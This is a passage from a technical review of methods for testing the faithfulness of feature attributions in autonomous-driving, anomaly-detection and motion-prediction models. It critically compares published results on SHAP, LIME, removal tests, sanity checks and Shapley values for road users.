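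*Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, compared another new method with seven existing ones on a camera-based network. One test measured how much of each attribution fell on the important kinds of object, such as cars or traffic lights. The researchers counted a kind of object as important only if several of the methods highlighted it. The test therefore rewards agreement with the majority, even though the methods may share errors because they all pass information backwards through the network.

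Like the baseline, the integration path can make two correct attributions disagree, because it changes how the total is split among the features but not the total itself. In the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$, the straight path gave each feature 0.5, whereas a path that raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The same paper states that the path should not, in theory, affect the results, and puts the differences seen in practice down to numerical approximation, but the difference in this example occurs even with exact arithmetic.

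Neither paper tested a network that takes scene graphs as input. WB-LRP was made for graph networks, but its low scores on the lane-change statistics are weak evidence of how it would perform on one. With graphs, an engineer also has to choose whether to remove a pedestrian by deleting the node or by setting its feature values to zero. Zeroing the values leaves the edges in place, so two cars connected only through the pedestrian's node can still exchange information through it, and the pedestrian's score may therefore depend on the removal method.

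### SHAP against LIME for vehicle anomalies

Other comparisons use models that detect vehicles behaving abnormally or sending false messages. *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) ranks features with SHAP, LIME and the DALEX toolkit for six kinds of model. One dataset has ten features, including lane alignment, speed and "location", which records whether a message reached its destination. For AdaBoost, a boosted model with 99% accuracy on these data, SHAP ranked location 10th, LIME ranked it 1st and DALEX ranked it 6th. SHAP and LIME shared two of their top five features, fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance, and the published ranks imply a rank correlation of −0.15. SHAP and DALEX shared four, with a correlation of 0.48.

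The other dataset, VeReMi, contains simulated positions and speeds in three dimensions. When the task was to separate normal from abnormal vehicles, all three methods ranked vertical speed fifth and vertical position last for every model. These shared rankings make the methods appear to agree more than they do. For the decision tree, SHAP and LIME have a rank correlation of 0.71 over all six features but 0 over the four horizontal ones.

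These rankings are averages over many examples, and the paper contains errors that call for caution. Its summary table lists location as SHAP's top feature in the ten-feature dataset, although SHAP ranked it 8th or 10th for every model. The SHAP and LIME rankings for the neural network are also identical in all ten places, which is suspicious given how much the two methods differ on the other models.

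*On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2024) compares SHAP and LIME on the same two datasets and kinds of model. SHAP's top features were generally more consistent across repeated calculations, while LIME was usually faster. On VeReMi, SHAP also concentrated importance in fewer features for all six models. This makes its attributions easier to read but not more likely to be correct.

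The paper also reports that SHAP was better than LIME at finding the features that matter in VeReMi, because accuracy fell further when the researchers removed SHAP's top features and retrained the models. The figures offer little support for this. After they removed four features, accuracy was about 0.68 with SHAP's ranking and 0.67 with LIME's, except for the random forest, which kept an accuracy of 0.75 with LIME's. If the rankings were the same as in the feature-ensemble paper, the researchers would have removed the same four features under both methods and left the same two, so the difference for the random forest could not show that SHAP had chosen better.

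## Tests of attributions against the model's own responses

When two methods rank the features behind a braking decision differently, an engineer can test them by changing the input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as each attribution predicts. Most faithfulness tests work this way, while others alter the model's weights or use a model already known to rely on particular features. All of these tests can expose bad attributions, but a good score is often weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, especially if the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

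### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order. Let $x_{-k}$ be the input without its $k$ highest-scoring features, and $x_{+k}$ the input with only those features. The two scores are averages over the steps:

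$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{+k}).$$

If the ranking is faithful, the output should collapse early under deletion (a low score) and recover early under insertion (a high score). Take again the model that brakes only if a pedestrian is both close and approaching, and add a third feature, rain, which it ignores:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
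|---|---|---|
| Close, approaching, rain | 0 | 0.67 |
| Close, rain, approaching | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rain, close, approaching | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The deletion test does not detect that the second ranking puts rain above "approaching", because removing "close" has already released the brakes. The insertion test detects this but cannot distinguish the second ranking from the third, so it makes sense to run both. Even then, a good result supports only the order of the features, not the size of their scores.

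The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. A black rectangle on the road ahead may look like an obstacle to a planner. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect on a network that classifies breast scans. When they replaced patches with a black far darker than anything in the scans, all the attribution methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking had 0.355, so the test could barely distinguish a good attribution from chance. When they instead excluded the patches from the network's computation, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures support this less well, since the same two methods led under all four replacements and the gaps between them were within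 the margin of error.

A misleading attribution can have a high insertion score. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for the sets of pixels with the best insertion curve. On one image network, the resulting maps scored 0.729, while the best existing method scored 0.487. But the same kind of search could make most networks predict a requested class from an entirely black image in 93 to 100% of attempts, so the mask itself was driving the output.

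Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. The optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, compared with 36 to 46% for existing methods, which suggests they relied on a different part of the network. They also had worse deletion scores than every existing method on the same images, so running both tests would have raised suspicion. Most attribution methods do not search for a high score. Those that do, such as the one Yang and colleagues applied to end-to-end planners, are more vulnerable to this problem, although that method also takes deletion into account.

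### Filling the gaps realistically

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to deal with the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from every image, train a new network on the altered images so that such inputs are familiar to it, and measure how far accuracy drops.

The drawback of ROAR is that it tests a new network. Model A from the earlier two-frame example reads only frame 4. If researchers remove frame 4 and retrain, the new model can read frame 5 and brake just as well. Accuracy does not drop, so an attribution that correctly ranked frame 4 first scores badly. ROAR is better at showing which features the task requires than which ones a deployed model uses.

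A further problem is that the gaps themselves carry information, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If a network must determine whether a pedestrian is on the left or the right, a good attribution marks the pedestrian, removal leaves a grey patch in the same place, and the retrained network can get the answer from the patch's position. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images.

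Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with direct neighbours counting twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, a program solves the equations for all of them together. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. A sound evaluation should give similar rankings either way. The table shows the rank correlations:

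| Rankings compared | Fixed filling value | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed filling value, the method that ranked best depended on the removal order. One variant of integrated gradients came last of four in one order and first in the other. With ROAD's filling, the rankings mostly agree, and retraining changes them so little that it can be skipped. Skipping it cuts the time to evaluate one method from over an hour to about 33 seconds, and the test then applies to the original network rather than a retrained one.

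Agreement between two removal orders does not prove that either is right, because both use the same filling and could share its errors. The method also suits small objects better than large ones. Averaging neighbouring pixels can plausibly replace a distant pedestrian with road surface, but it would turn a lorry that takes up half the image into an unrealistic blur.

### Networks with random weights

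Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attributions by changing the model rather than the input. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attributions after each step. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it performed no better than chance on new images. An attribution that stays the same under these changes cannot depend on what the original network learned.

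The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Guided Grad-CAM also had the worst scores on the camera network in the comparison by Shi and colleagues.

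The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. After randomization, the object's outline was still visible in the heat map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. An engineer who looked only at the heat map could mistake a random network's attribution for a sensible explanation.

A method can also fail this test because of the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that if a picture contains a single object on a plain background, there is little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. The paper therefore used pictures that combined two objects, with one network trained to recognise the first and another the second. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and its maps differed visibly from those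 for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome also depends on how the random weights are drawn.

The test can rule out a method for validation work, but passing it does not show that the method highlights the right features. A method that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would pass easily, because its output would change whenever any weight did.

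It takes little compute, though, and would be a useful control in driving research. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to pretrained object detectors. They could also be applied to the graph neural networks in *Rashomon in the Streets*, where integrated gradients selected the most relevant road user. If integrated gradients selected the human-labelled road user about as often with an untrained network as with a trained one, the matches with human labels would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

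### Models with known reasons

The most direct test is to compare an attribution with the correct one, which requires knowing what the model relies on. Researchers often try to arrange this through the data. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) presents ShapeGGen, which generates artificial graphs together with the explanation a correct attribution should give. Users can vary the size of the graphs, the number of edges per node, and whether linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. ShapeGGen is part of GraphXAI, a software library that also contains real graphs with known explanations, as well as metrics for comparing methods.

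For scene graphs, one could similarly generate traffic in which the car brakes exactly when a pedestrian is very close in frame 5, and check whether the attributions point to that feature. But if pedestrian distance always matches in frames 4 and 5, the trained network may use frame 4 instead, and the benchmark would count a faithful attribution to frame 4 as an error.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, make this objection to several such benchmarks, including that of Agarwal and colleagues. For example, they trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects in the centre.

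In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that they know how much each pixel matters to its output. The main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and its task is to name the most common colour among the patches in an image. One part detects the exact colours and another counts the pixels of each, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and the background does not matter. They scored each attribution from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the pixels' known importance, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

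DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong, so it failed when the researchers scored positive and negative contributions separately. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. Integrated gradients passed with the true background colour as its baseline and failed with black, even though the background was a very dark grey.

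The last result may partly reflect a mismatch in baselines. The answer key defines relevance by comparison with the background colour, while integrated gradients was computed against a black baseline. This is still a practical problem for engineers, because a real street scene has no known "true" baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also used their network to test common faithfulness measures. They built one version that ignores colours it was not designed for, and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by these measures and compared the result with the ranking based on the known reasons. Sensitivity-n, described earlier, correlates a group's total score with the effect of removing that group.

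| Rank correlation with the known answer | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Network reacts unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When the network reacted unpredictably, the insertion test was useless for choosing an attribution method. Sensitivity-n performed best. This is mildly reassuring about the comparison by Shi and colleagues, who used sensitivity-n on two driving networks.

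A method that fails in AttributionLab cannot be relied on for every network of that type. Passing shows much less, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a hand-built network that counts pixels does not fully resemble a trained one. The correct answer is also close to a simple sum, whereas a braking decision may depend on combinations such as "close and approaching". The experiments cover only image-type networks, so they do not show how attribution methods would perform on a hand-built graph network.

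Faithfulness scores may not carry over from one trained network to another. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained image networks with different loss functions and explained them with the same methods, mainly Grad-CAM. The attributions tended to be more faithful for networks that had learned to place images of the same class close together than for conventionally trained ones. A faithfulness score thus describes a method applied to a particular model, so a developer who changes the training procedure should measure it again.

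### Five expected relations

For real data, where nobody knows the correct attribution, one can at least check whether attributions and responses fit together. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester does not need to know the right output for any single input, only how the outputs for related inputs should compare. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker and colleagues propose five such relations:

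1. Shifting the feature with the highest score should change the prediction more than shifting the one with the lowest score by the same amount.
2. If two models have the same top feature, shifting it should move both predictions in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is.
4. Shifting a feature with a score near zero should change neither the prediction nor the attribution by much.
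5. The effects of shifting the top two features should be in roughly the same proportion as their scores.

The data have nothing to do with driving. One dataset contains 20,640 records of Californian house prices with 8 features, the other 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. For each dataset, Spieker and colleagues trained the same 85 candidate models from six families, ranging from linear regression to neural networks. They kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They then computed SHAP and LIME attributions for 50 test inputs per dataset. The table shows how often each relation failed:

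| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top feature outweighs bottom feature | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| 2. Same top feature, same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 3. Different top features, different sensitivities | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| 4. Low-scoring features have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Effects proportional to scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

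The first relation compares only the two extremes. Across all features, the rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, but only about 0.3 for both on wine, where the chemical measurements are correlated. Random attributions would have a correlation of about 0, so both methods' scores contain information about the models.

Failures of the fourth relation matter most to a safety case. More than a quarter of the features that the attributions marked as unimportant still noticeably changed the prediction or the attribution when shifted. A low score for billboards is therefore weak support for a developer's claim that a planner ignores them.

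The fifth relation failed in 33 to 70% of cases, so a feature with twice the score often does not have twice the effect. But a correct attribution can also fail this relation. Suppose a braking score is twice a pedestrian's closeness plus the pedestrian's speed of approach, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The pedestrian in the scene is 0.1 closer than average and approaching 1.0 faster. Relative to the average scene, the exact Shapley values are 0.2 for closeness and 1.0 for speed. But shifting closeness changes the output twice as much as shifting speed by the same amount. The first and fifth relations therefore both fail, even though the attribution is correct.

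Bilodeau and colleagues describe this gap between SHAP scores and local behaviour in their impossibility theorem. LIME fits a straight line around the input, which is closer to what a shift measures, and that may be why it did somewhat better on housing. Spieker and colleagues therefore say that a violation calls for further analysis and does not necessarily mean the attribution method has failed.

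### Artifact of the method or ambiguity in the problem?

The third relation is the most directly relevant to cases where retrained models have different explanations. If two equally good models really rely on different features, they should respond differently when those features change. In 66 to 76% of the cases where their top features differed, the models did not respond as expected. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artifacts of the attribution method and do not reflect how the models behave.

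This is in tension with *Rashomon in the Streets*, in which the same three researchers and two colleagues described the ambiguity of explanations as inherent in the problem. If differences in SHAP rankings often do not correspond to differences in the models' behaviour, some of the disagreement they measured between driving models may also have come from SHAP. That experiment cannot rule this out because it compared attributions only with each other and with human labels.

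The newer result does not settle the question either. The relation holds only if two comparisons are correct, one for each model. If each were correct half the time by chance, independently of the other, both would be correct in 25% of cases and the relation would fail in 75%. The measured rates are therefore about what would be expected if the attributions carried no information about which model is more sensitive to which feature, and the paper confirms that they are close to the rates for random attributions. This fits the conclusion that the differences are artifacts.

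But it also fits another explanation. All the selected models are based on trees, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. A fixed shift may cross a threshold in one model and fall just short of one in another, even if the second model relies more on the feature overall. Two models could also differ mainly at feature values between the baseline and the input, a difference that SHAP would capture but a small shift would not. Repeating the test with several shift sizes would show how much this matters. Spieker and colleagues chose one size from preliminary trials and acknowledge that the results are sensitive to it.

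The two datasets are also much easier than driving. With SHAP, the top features differed in only 10 to 12% of the comparisons between two models, and the models had only 8 or 11 features. The driving models had 42 or 45, many of them repeating the same relation in successive frames. It is quite possible that most differences are artifacts when the top features rarely differ, and that more of them are real when the data contain many interchangeable features. Applying the third relation to the boosted trees from the driving experiment would test this directly.

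With LIME, the top features differed even less often, in 3% of comparisons on housing and less than 0.1% on wine. All 27 wine models had practically the same top feature for every test input. At one point the paper takes this to mean that the models reflect the true importance of the features, but its discussion section warns that LIME may be hiding real differences between the models.

The caution is justified. A method that named the same feature for every model would produce the same result, so agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the method would have disagreed had the models been different. SHAP found different top features among the same wine models in 12% of comparisons, and the models also behaved differently. Although LIME gave them the same top feature, shifting that feature moved two models' predictions in opposite directions 14% of the time. The lack of variety is less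 surprising for housing, where all 16 models were boosted trees. They may well be just four configurations with four random seeds each, since the experiment included four boosting variants and four seeds.

### Logical checks on boosted trees

The tests so far try a limited number of altered inputs. For boosted trees, a program can check every possible input at once. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) translates an XGBoost model into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that matches the original on all the features in the explanation but leads to a different prediction. If there is none, the explanation is sufficient in the sense defined earlier, meaning that fixing those features guarantees the output.

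The paper's introductory example is a small model that classifies animals. To explain why the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, a method called Anchor returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad fits the rule too, yet the model classifies it as an amphibian. Judging by the published formulas, the model also does not use hair or teeth at all, which the paper does not mention. It does use the tail, which the rule omits. The solver's explanation includes the tail and guarantees the prediction.

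Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the check on five datasets about people, such as loan applicants and released prisoners, with models of 50 trees per class. Anchor returns a set of features directly. For LIME, they took as many features as a correct explanation of the same prediction needed. The table shows how often the chosen features did not guarantee the prediction:

| Dataset | LIME | Anchor |
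|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Loans (lending) | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Released prisoners (recidivism) | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Defendants (compas) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Credit risk (german) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Neural networks are harder to check in this way, but the results are similar. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested Anchor and another sampling method on neural networks and found that at most 25% of the methods' explanations were sufficient.

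These failure rates are high partly because a single counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to fail an explanation. LIME and Anchor describe a model's behaviour near one input and do not guarantee that the explanation holds for all inputs. In a safety case, this strict standard is appropriate for an absolute claim, such as that the car always brakes when a pedestrian is very close and approaching. It is too strict if the claim is only that those two features mattered in one scene.

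The solver treats the features as independent, so it may reject an explanation because of an impossible counterexample, such as a person who is a husband but not married, or a pedestrian who is very close in one frame and very far away in the next. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) therefore extract rules from the training data, such as "a husband is married", and let the solver consider only inputs that obey them. They show that explanations from SHAP, LIME and Anchor can count as correct considerably more often with such rules.

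This remedy needs care in driving because the method keeps any rule that has no exceptions in the training data, and something that never happened in the recordings may still happen on the road. If the recordings contain no pedestrians on motorways, the program could learn that pedestrians are never there and remove the scene in which a safety engineer would most want to know what the model does. Yu and colleagues report which rules each explanation relied on, so an engineer can at least review them and remove those that hold only in the recordings.

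## What removing road users shows about motion prediction

Motion prediction models usually work from the past paths of all nearby road users. Treating each road user as one feature makes attributions easier to test by removal, because a street with one fewer cyclist is still an ordinary scene, unlike a camera image with a blacked-out patch.

### Shapley values for neighbours

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) computed Shapley values for each neighbour of a target (the person or vehicle whose path the model predicts) and for the target's own past path. They removed a neighbour by cutting the edge between it and the target in the model's graph, and removed the past path by replacing it with that of a stationary target.

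The scores divide up the model's error, not its prediction. A neighbour scores well if including it brings the prediction closer to the path the target really took. For each scene, the researchers kept the score of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged over the dataset:

$$\text{social interaction score} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_j \phi_j\bigr],$$

where a positive $\phi_j$ means that neighbour $j$ reduced the error. As a control, they added a random road user from another scene or another moment, which should score about zero.

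The analysis covered three published predictors (Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet) and a stronger variant of Trajectron++. The data included nuScenes and two datasets of pedestrian and campus traffic, ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset. On these three datasets, the most helpful neighbour scored close to zero, about the same as the random one. Removing every neighbour left the average error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes unchanged at 0.49.

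The same models did use neighbours on SportVU, which records the movements of professional basketball players. Removing the neighbours raised Trajectron++'s error at the end of the predicted path from 5.31 to 8.98. The architecture can therefore learn interactions, and the scores can detect them. The traffic recordings may contain too few scenes in which one road user's path depends on another's.

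Makansi and colleagues conclude that on the common benchmarks the models use only the target's own past. Attribution scores based on error cannot quite establish this, because they can miss a change in the prediction. Suppose a predicted path ends 1 metre to the left of the true one with a cyclist present, and 1 metre to the right with the cyclist removed. The prediction moved by 2 metres, but the error is 1 metre both times, so the cyclist's score is zero. To find out what the model reacts to, an engineer needs scores based on the prediction itself.

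### Road users that a driver would ignore

A year later, in *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people which road users mattered and deleted the rest from the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Labellers watched 20-second clips and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including through something it was likely to do. They were told to mark any they were unsure about. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as mattering if at least one of them marked it.

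Even this lenient rule selected only 13% of road users on average. Most of those had all five votes, but 24% had just one. The labelled road users were on average 28 metres from the autonomous vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

Roelofs and colleagues then measured how much deletions changed the error in predicting the vehicle's own path. Each model outputs six possible paths, and the error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. Because deletions reduced the error in some scenes and increased it in others, the researchers averaged the size of the change, ignoring its direction. The table gives the results in metres for the three models trained to predict only the vehicle's path:

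| Model | Original error | Change: all unlabelled removed | Change: equal number of unlabelled removed | Change: all labelled removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.122 |

"Equal number" means that the researchers deleted as many unlabelled road users, chosen at random, as the scene had labelled ones.

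Deleting every road user a driver would ignore changed the errors by 26 to 38% of their original size, almost as much as deleting everyone who mattered, but it removed nearly seven times as many road users. When equal numbers were removed, deleting those labelled as mattering to the driver had about two and a half to three times the effect, so the models did distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

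The average changes are small in absolute terms, and in most scenes the error changed by no more than 10 centimetres. The safety concern is the minority of scenes where the error changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one of these scenes, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the deletion.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models use parked cars and bystanders to infer where the road is, even though they also receive a detailed map. They also suggest that streets with so few road users are rare in the training data, which would explain why deleting more road users had a larger effect. It would also weaken the advantage of removing whole objects over blacking out pixels, because emptying a busy junction, unlike removing one cyclist, may not leave a normal scene.

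The amount of training data also mattered. For a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict every road user, the relative change fell from 37% with a tenth of the data to 25% with all of it. Some of the reliance on bystanders therefore probably comes from overfitting, which a developer can reduce without changing the architecture.

### Newer predictors

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, applied Shapley values to five more recent predictors, published between 2022 and 2024. Like Makansi and colleagues, they attributed the error, measured here by the negative log-likelihood, which is high if the model considered the real path unlikely. They called a road user helpful if its score showed that it lowered this error, and then ran each model with all road users, only the helpful ones, or none. The table gives the distance between the real path and the closest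 prediction (figures for different datasets are not comparable):

| Model | Dataset | All road users | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop (two targets at once) | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Neighbouring road users matter more here than in the 2021 results. Including them cuts the error by about 20% for the three Waymo models and by 6 to 7% for the two nuScenes models. Some of that gain may again arise because empty scenes are unfamiliar to the models.

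Jost and colleagues stress the middle column of results and call it a critical flaw that many road users make the predictions worse. For MTR and EDA, these road users add only about half a centimetre of error, which is within the variation between training runs. The effect is larger for the other three models, but the comparison makes the "helpful" group look better than it is, because the researchers chose its members using the real path, which no model could know while driving. If ten parked cars each nudged the prediction slightly to the left or right at random, keeping only the cars whose nudge happened to point towards the real path would improve the prediction, even if none of them contained any useful information.

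The retraining experiment is more informative. It computed the scores for one QEANet model using five inference seeds, which change the random numbers used when the model runs, and for five QEANet models trained with different seeds. Most road users were consistently helpful or consistently harmful across runs of the single model, but agreement between the five models was close to the random baseline. If each model had an even chance of scoring a road user as helpful or harmful, all five would agree on only about 6% of road users.

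When the researchers repeated the calculation on the same QEANet model, a control missing from *Rashomon in the Streets*, the scores barely changed, so noise in the calculation is a poor explanation for the disagreement. An investigator can therefore get a reproducible answer about which road users helped the deployed version, but should not expect it to hold for the next version.

The agreement measure depends only on whether each score is positive or negative, so a distant parked car with a negligible score counts as much as the car ahead. Disagreement could be much lower for the few road users with large effects.

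The same limitation affects Jost and colleagues' comparison with the human labels from CausalAgents. Across five MTR models, labelled road users were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and unlabelled ones matched the random baseline. The researchers take this to mean that the model does not prioritise the road users that matter.

Their own removal test suggests the opposite. Deleting the labelled road users changed MTR's error by an average of 62%, while deleting all the others changed it by 13%. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%. Both models therefore react far more strongly to the road users that people consider relevant, even though there are fewer of them. The results are compatible because a model can rely heavily on a road user whether or not that improves its accuracy in a given scene. A good model's error should also change a lot when the labelled road users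 disappear. If the car ahead is gone, the model should predict that the vehicle drives faster, which takes the prediction further from the recorded path.

The gap between the two groups is much wider than it was for the 2022 models. But the two studies trained and evaluated their models differently, so the improvement may not be due to the newer architectures.

### Attention weights in driving graphs

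Attention offers a cheaper way to rank road users because the network computes the weights anyway. In a typical graph-attention layer, road user $i$ collects information from its neighbours $j$ as a weighted sum,

$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W z_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1,$$

where $z_j$ is the list of numbers that describes neighbour $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight.

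The weights always sum to 1, so a pedestrian who is the only neighbour gets a weight of 1 even if the information does not help the prediction. A high weight also has little effect if $W z_j$ is close to zero or if later layers discard the result. A plot of the weights, such as the coloured scene graphs of Malawade and colleagues, therefore shows only where the network collected information.

Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023) went further in *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations* with XHGP, a predictor whose graph contains vehicles, pedestrians and stretches of lane. XHGP has one set of attention weights for individual neighbours and another for types of relation, such as pedestrian to vehicle. They combined the two sets and drew the result as lines of varying thickness between road users. They also applied GNNExplainer, which searches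 for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction.

For selected scenes, the pictures look sensible. When the car turns right at a junction, for example, GNNExplainer gives the most weight to the pedestrians crossing the road. The paper also reports two numerical tests over many scenes. The first removes the highlighted parts of the graph and counts how often the predicted path moves by 2 metres or more. The second keeps only the highlighted parts and makes the same count. If the highlighted parts are the ones that matter to the prediction, the path should move that far often in the first test and rarely in the second.

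| Method | Prediction changed after removing the highlighted parts | Prediction changed after keeping only those parts | Share of the graph not highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 57% | 96% | 64% |
| GNNExplainer | 47% | 97% | 81% |

Both methods did badly on the second test. The highlighted parts preserved the prediction in only 3 to 4% of scenes, although GNNExplainer is designed to find parts that preserve it. The paper notes only that the two methods have similar scores. One possible reason for the low scores is the strict cut-off, which discarded every part with an importance below 0.8 and may have removed lanes that the prediction depended on. The first test is hard to judge because there is no comparison with randomly chosen parts. Attention also highlighted nearly twice as much of the graph as GNNExplainer, so removing its selection would tend to have a larger effect anyway.

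Removing whole categories of object gave clearer results. When the model predicted five paths, its error rose from 1.27 to 2.72 metres without lanes, but only to 1.38 metres without other road users. The lines between road users may show which ones the model attends to most, but removing all the other road users made little difference to its accuracy on nuScenes.

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also altered individual scenes. In one, they removed the vehicle ahead and rerouted a bicycle across the target's path, and seven of the ten predicted paths slowed sharply. This shows that XHGP can react to a cyclist, but they did not check whether its attention weights predicted how strongly it would react.

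Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023) compared attention with performance in *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, though for a different task. Their network, SEM-GAT, estimates how a vehicle has moved between two lidar scans by matching points in one scan to points in the other. The features are classes of object, such as poles, pavements and fences. The researchers masked the classes with the highest attention and measured how much the distribution of attention and the accuracy each changed.

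When they masked one class at a time, the two changes were strongly linearly correlated, and the two measures ranked the classes the same way in ten of eleven recordings. This is better evidence than a picture, but class size could explain some of the agreement. A class with more points tends to hold more of the total attention and also supplies more matches, so removing it would affect both measures. Panagiotaki and colleagues argue that single classes are too small for this to matter. Masking equal numbers of randomly chosen points would have tested that directly.

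SEM-GAT is also an unusually favourable case, because the attention weights directly set how much each pair of points counts when the network aligns the two scans. In a motion predictor, several more layers typically separate the weights from the predicted path. The result therefore gives little reason to trust attention to explain why a planner braked.

### What a relevance label measures

A label that marks a pedestrian as relevant can mean that the model used information about the pedestrian, that a person would have used it, or that the pedestrian caused the recorded driver to act. A single scene is enough to show that these meanings differ.

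A van has stopped in the lane next to the car, just before a crossing, and a pedestrian is stepping out in front of it. The model predicts that the car will stop. It still predicts a stop if an engineer deletes the pedestrian, but if she deletes the van instead, it predicts that the car will drive on. The model learned to react to the van because, in the training data, a van waiting at a crossing nearly always had a pedestrian in front of it.

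An attribution that credits only the van is faithful but implausible, since a labeller would mark the pedestrian. Crediting the pedestrian would match the label, but this plausible attribution would be unfaithful and would hide a dangerous fault, because the model may not stop for a pedestrian who crosses when there is no van. The recorded driver may have stopped for neither of them, perhaps to let a passenger out, and the recording would look the same.

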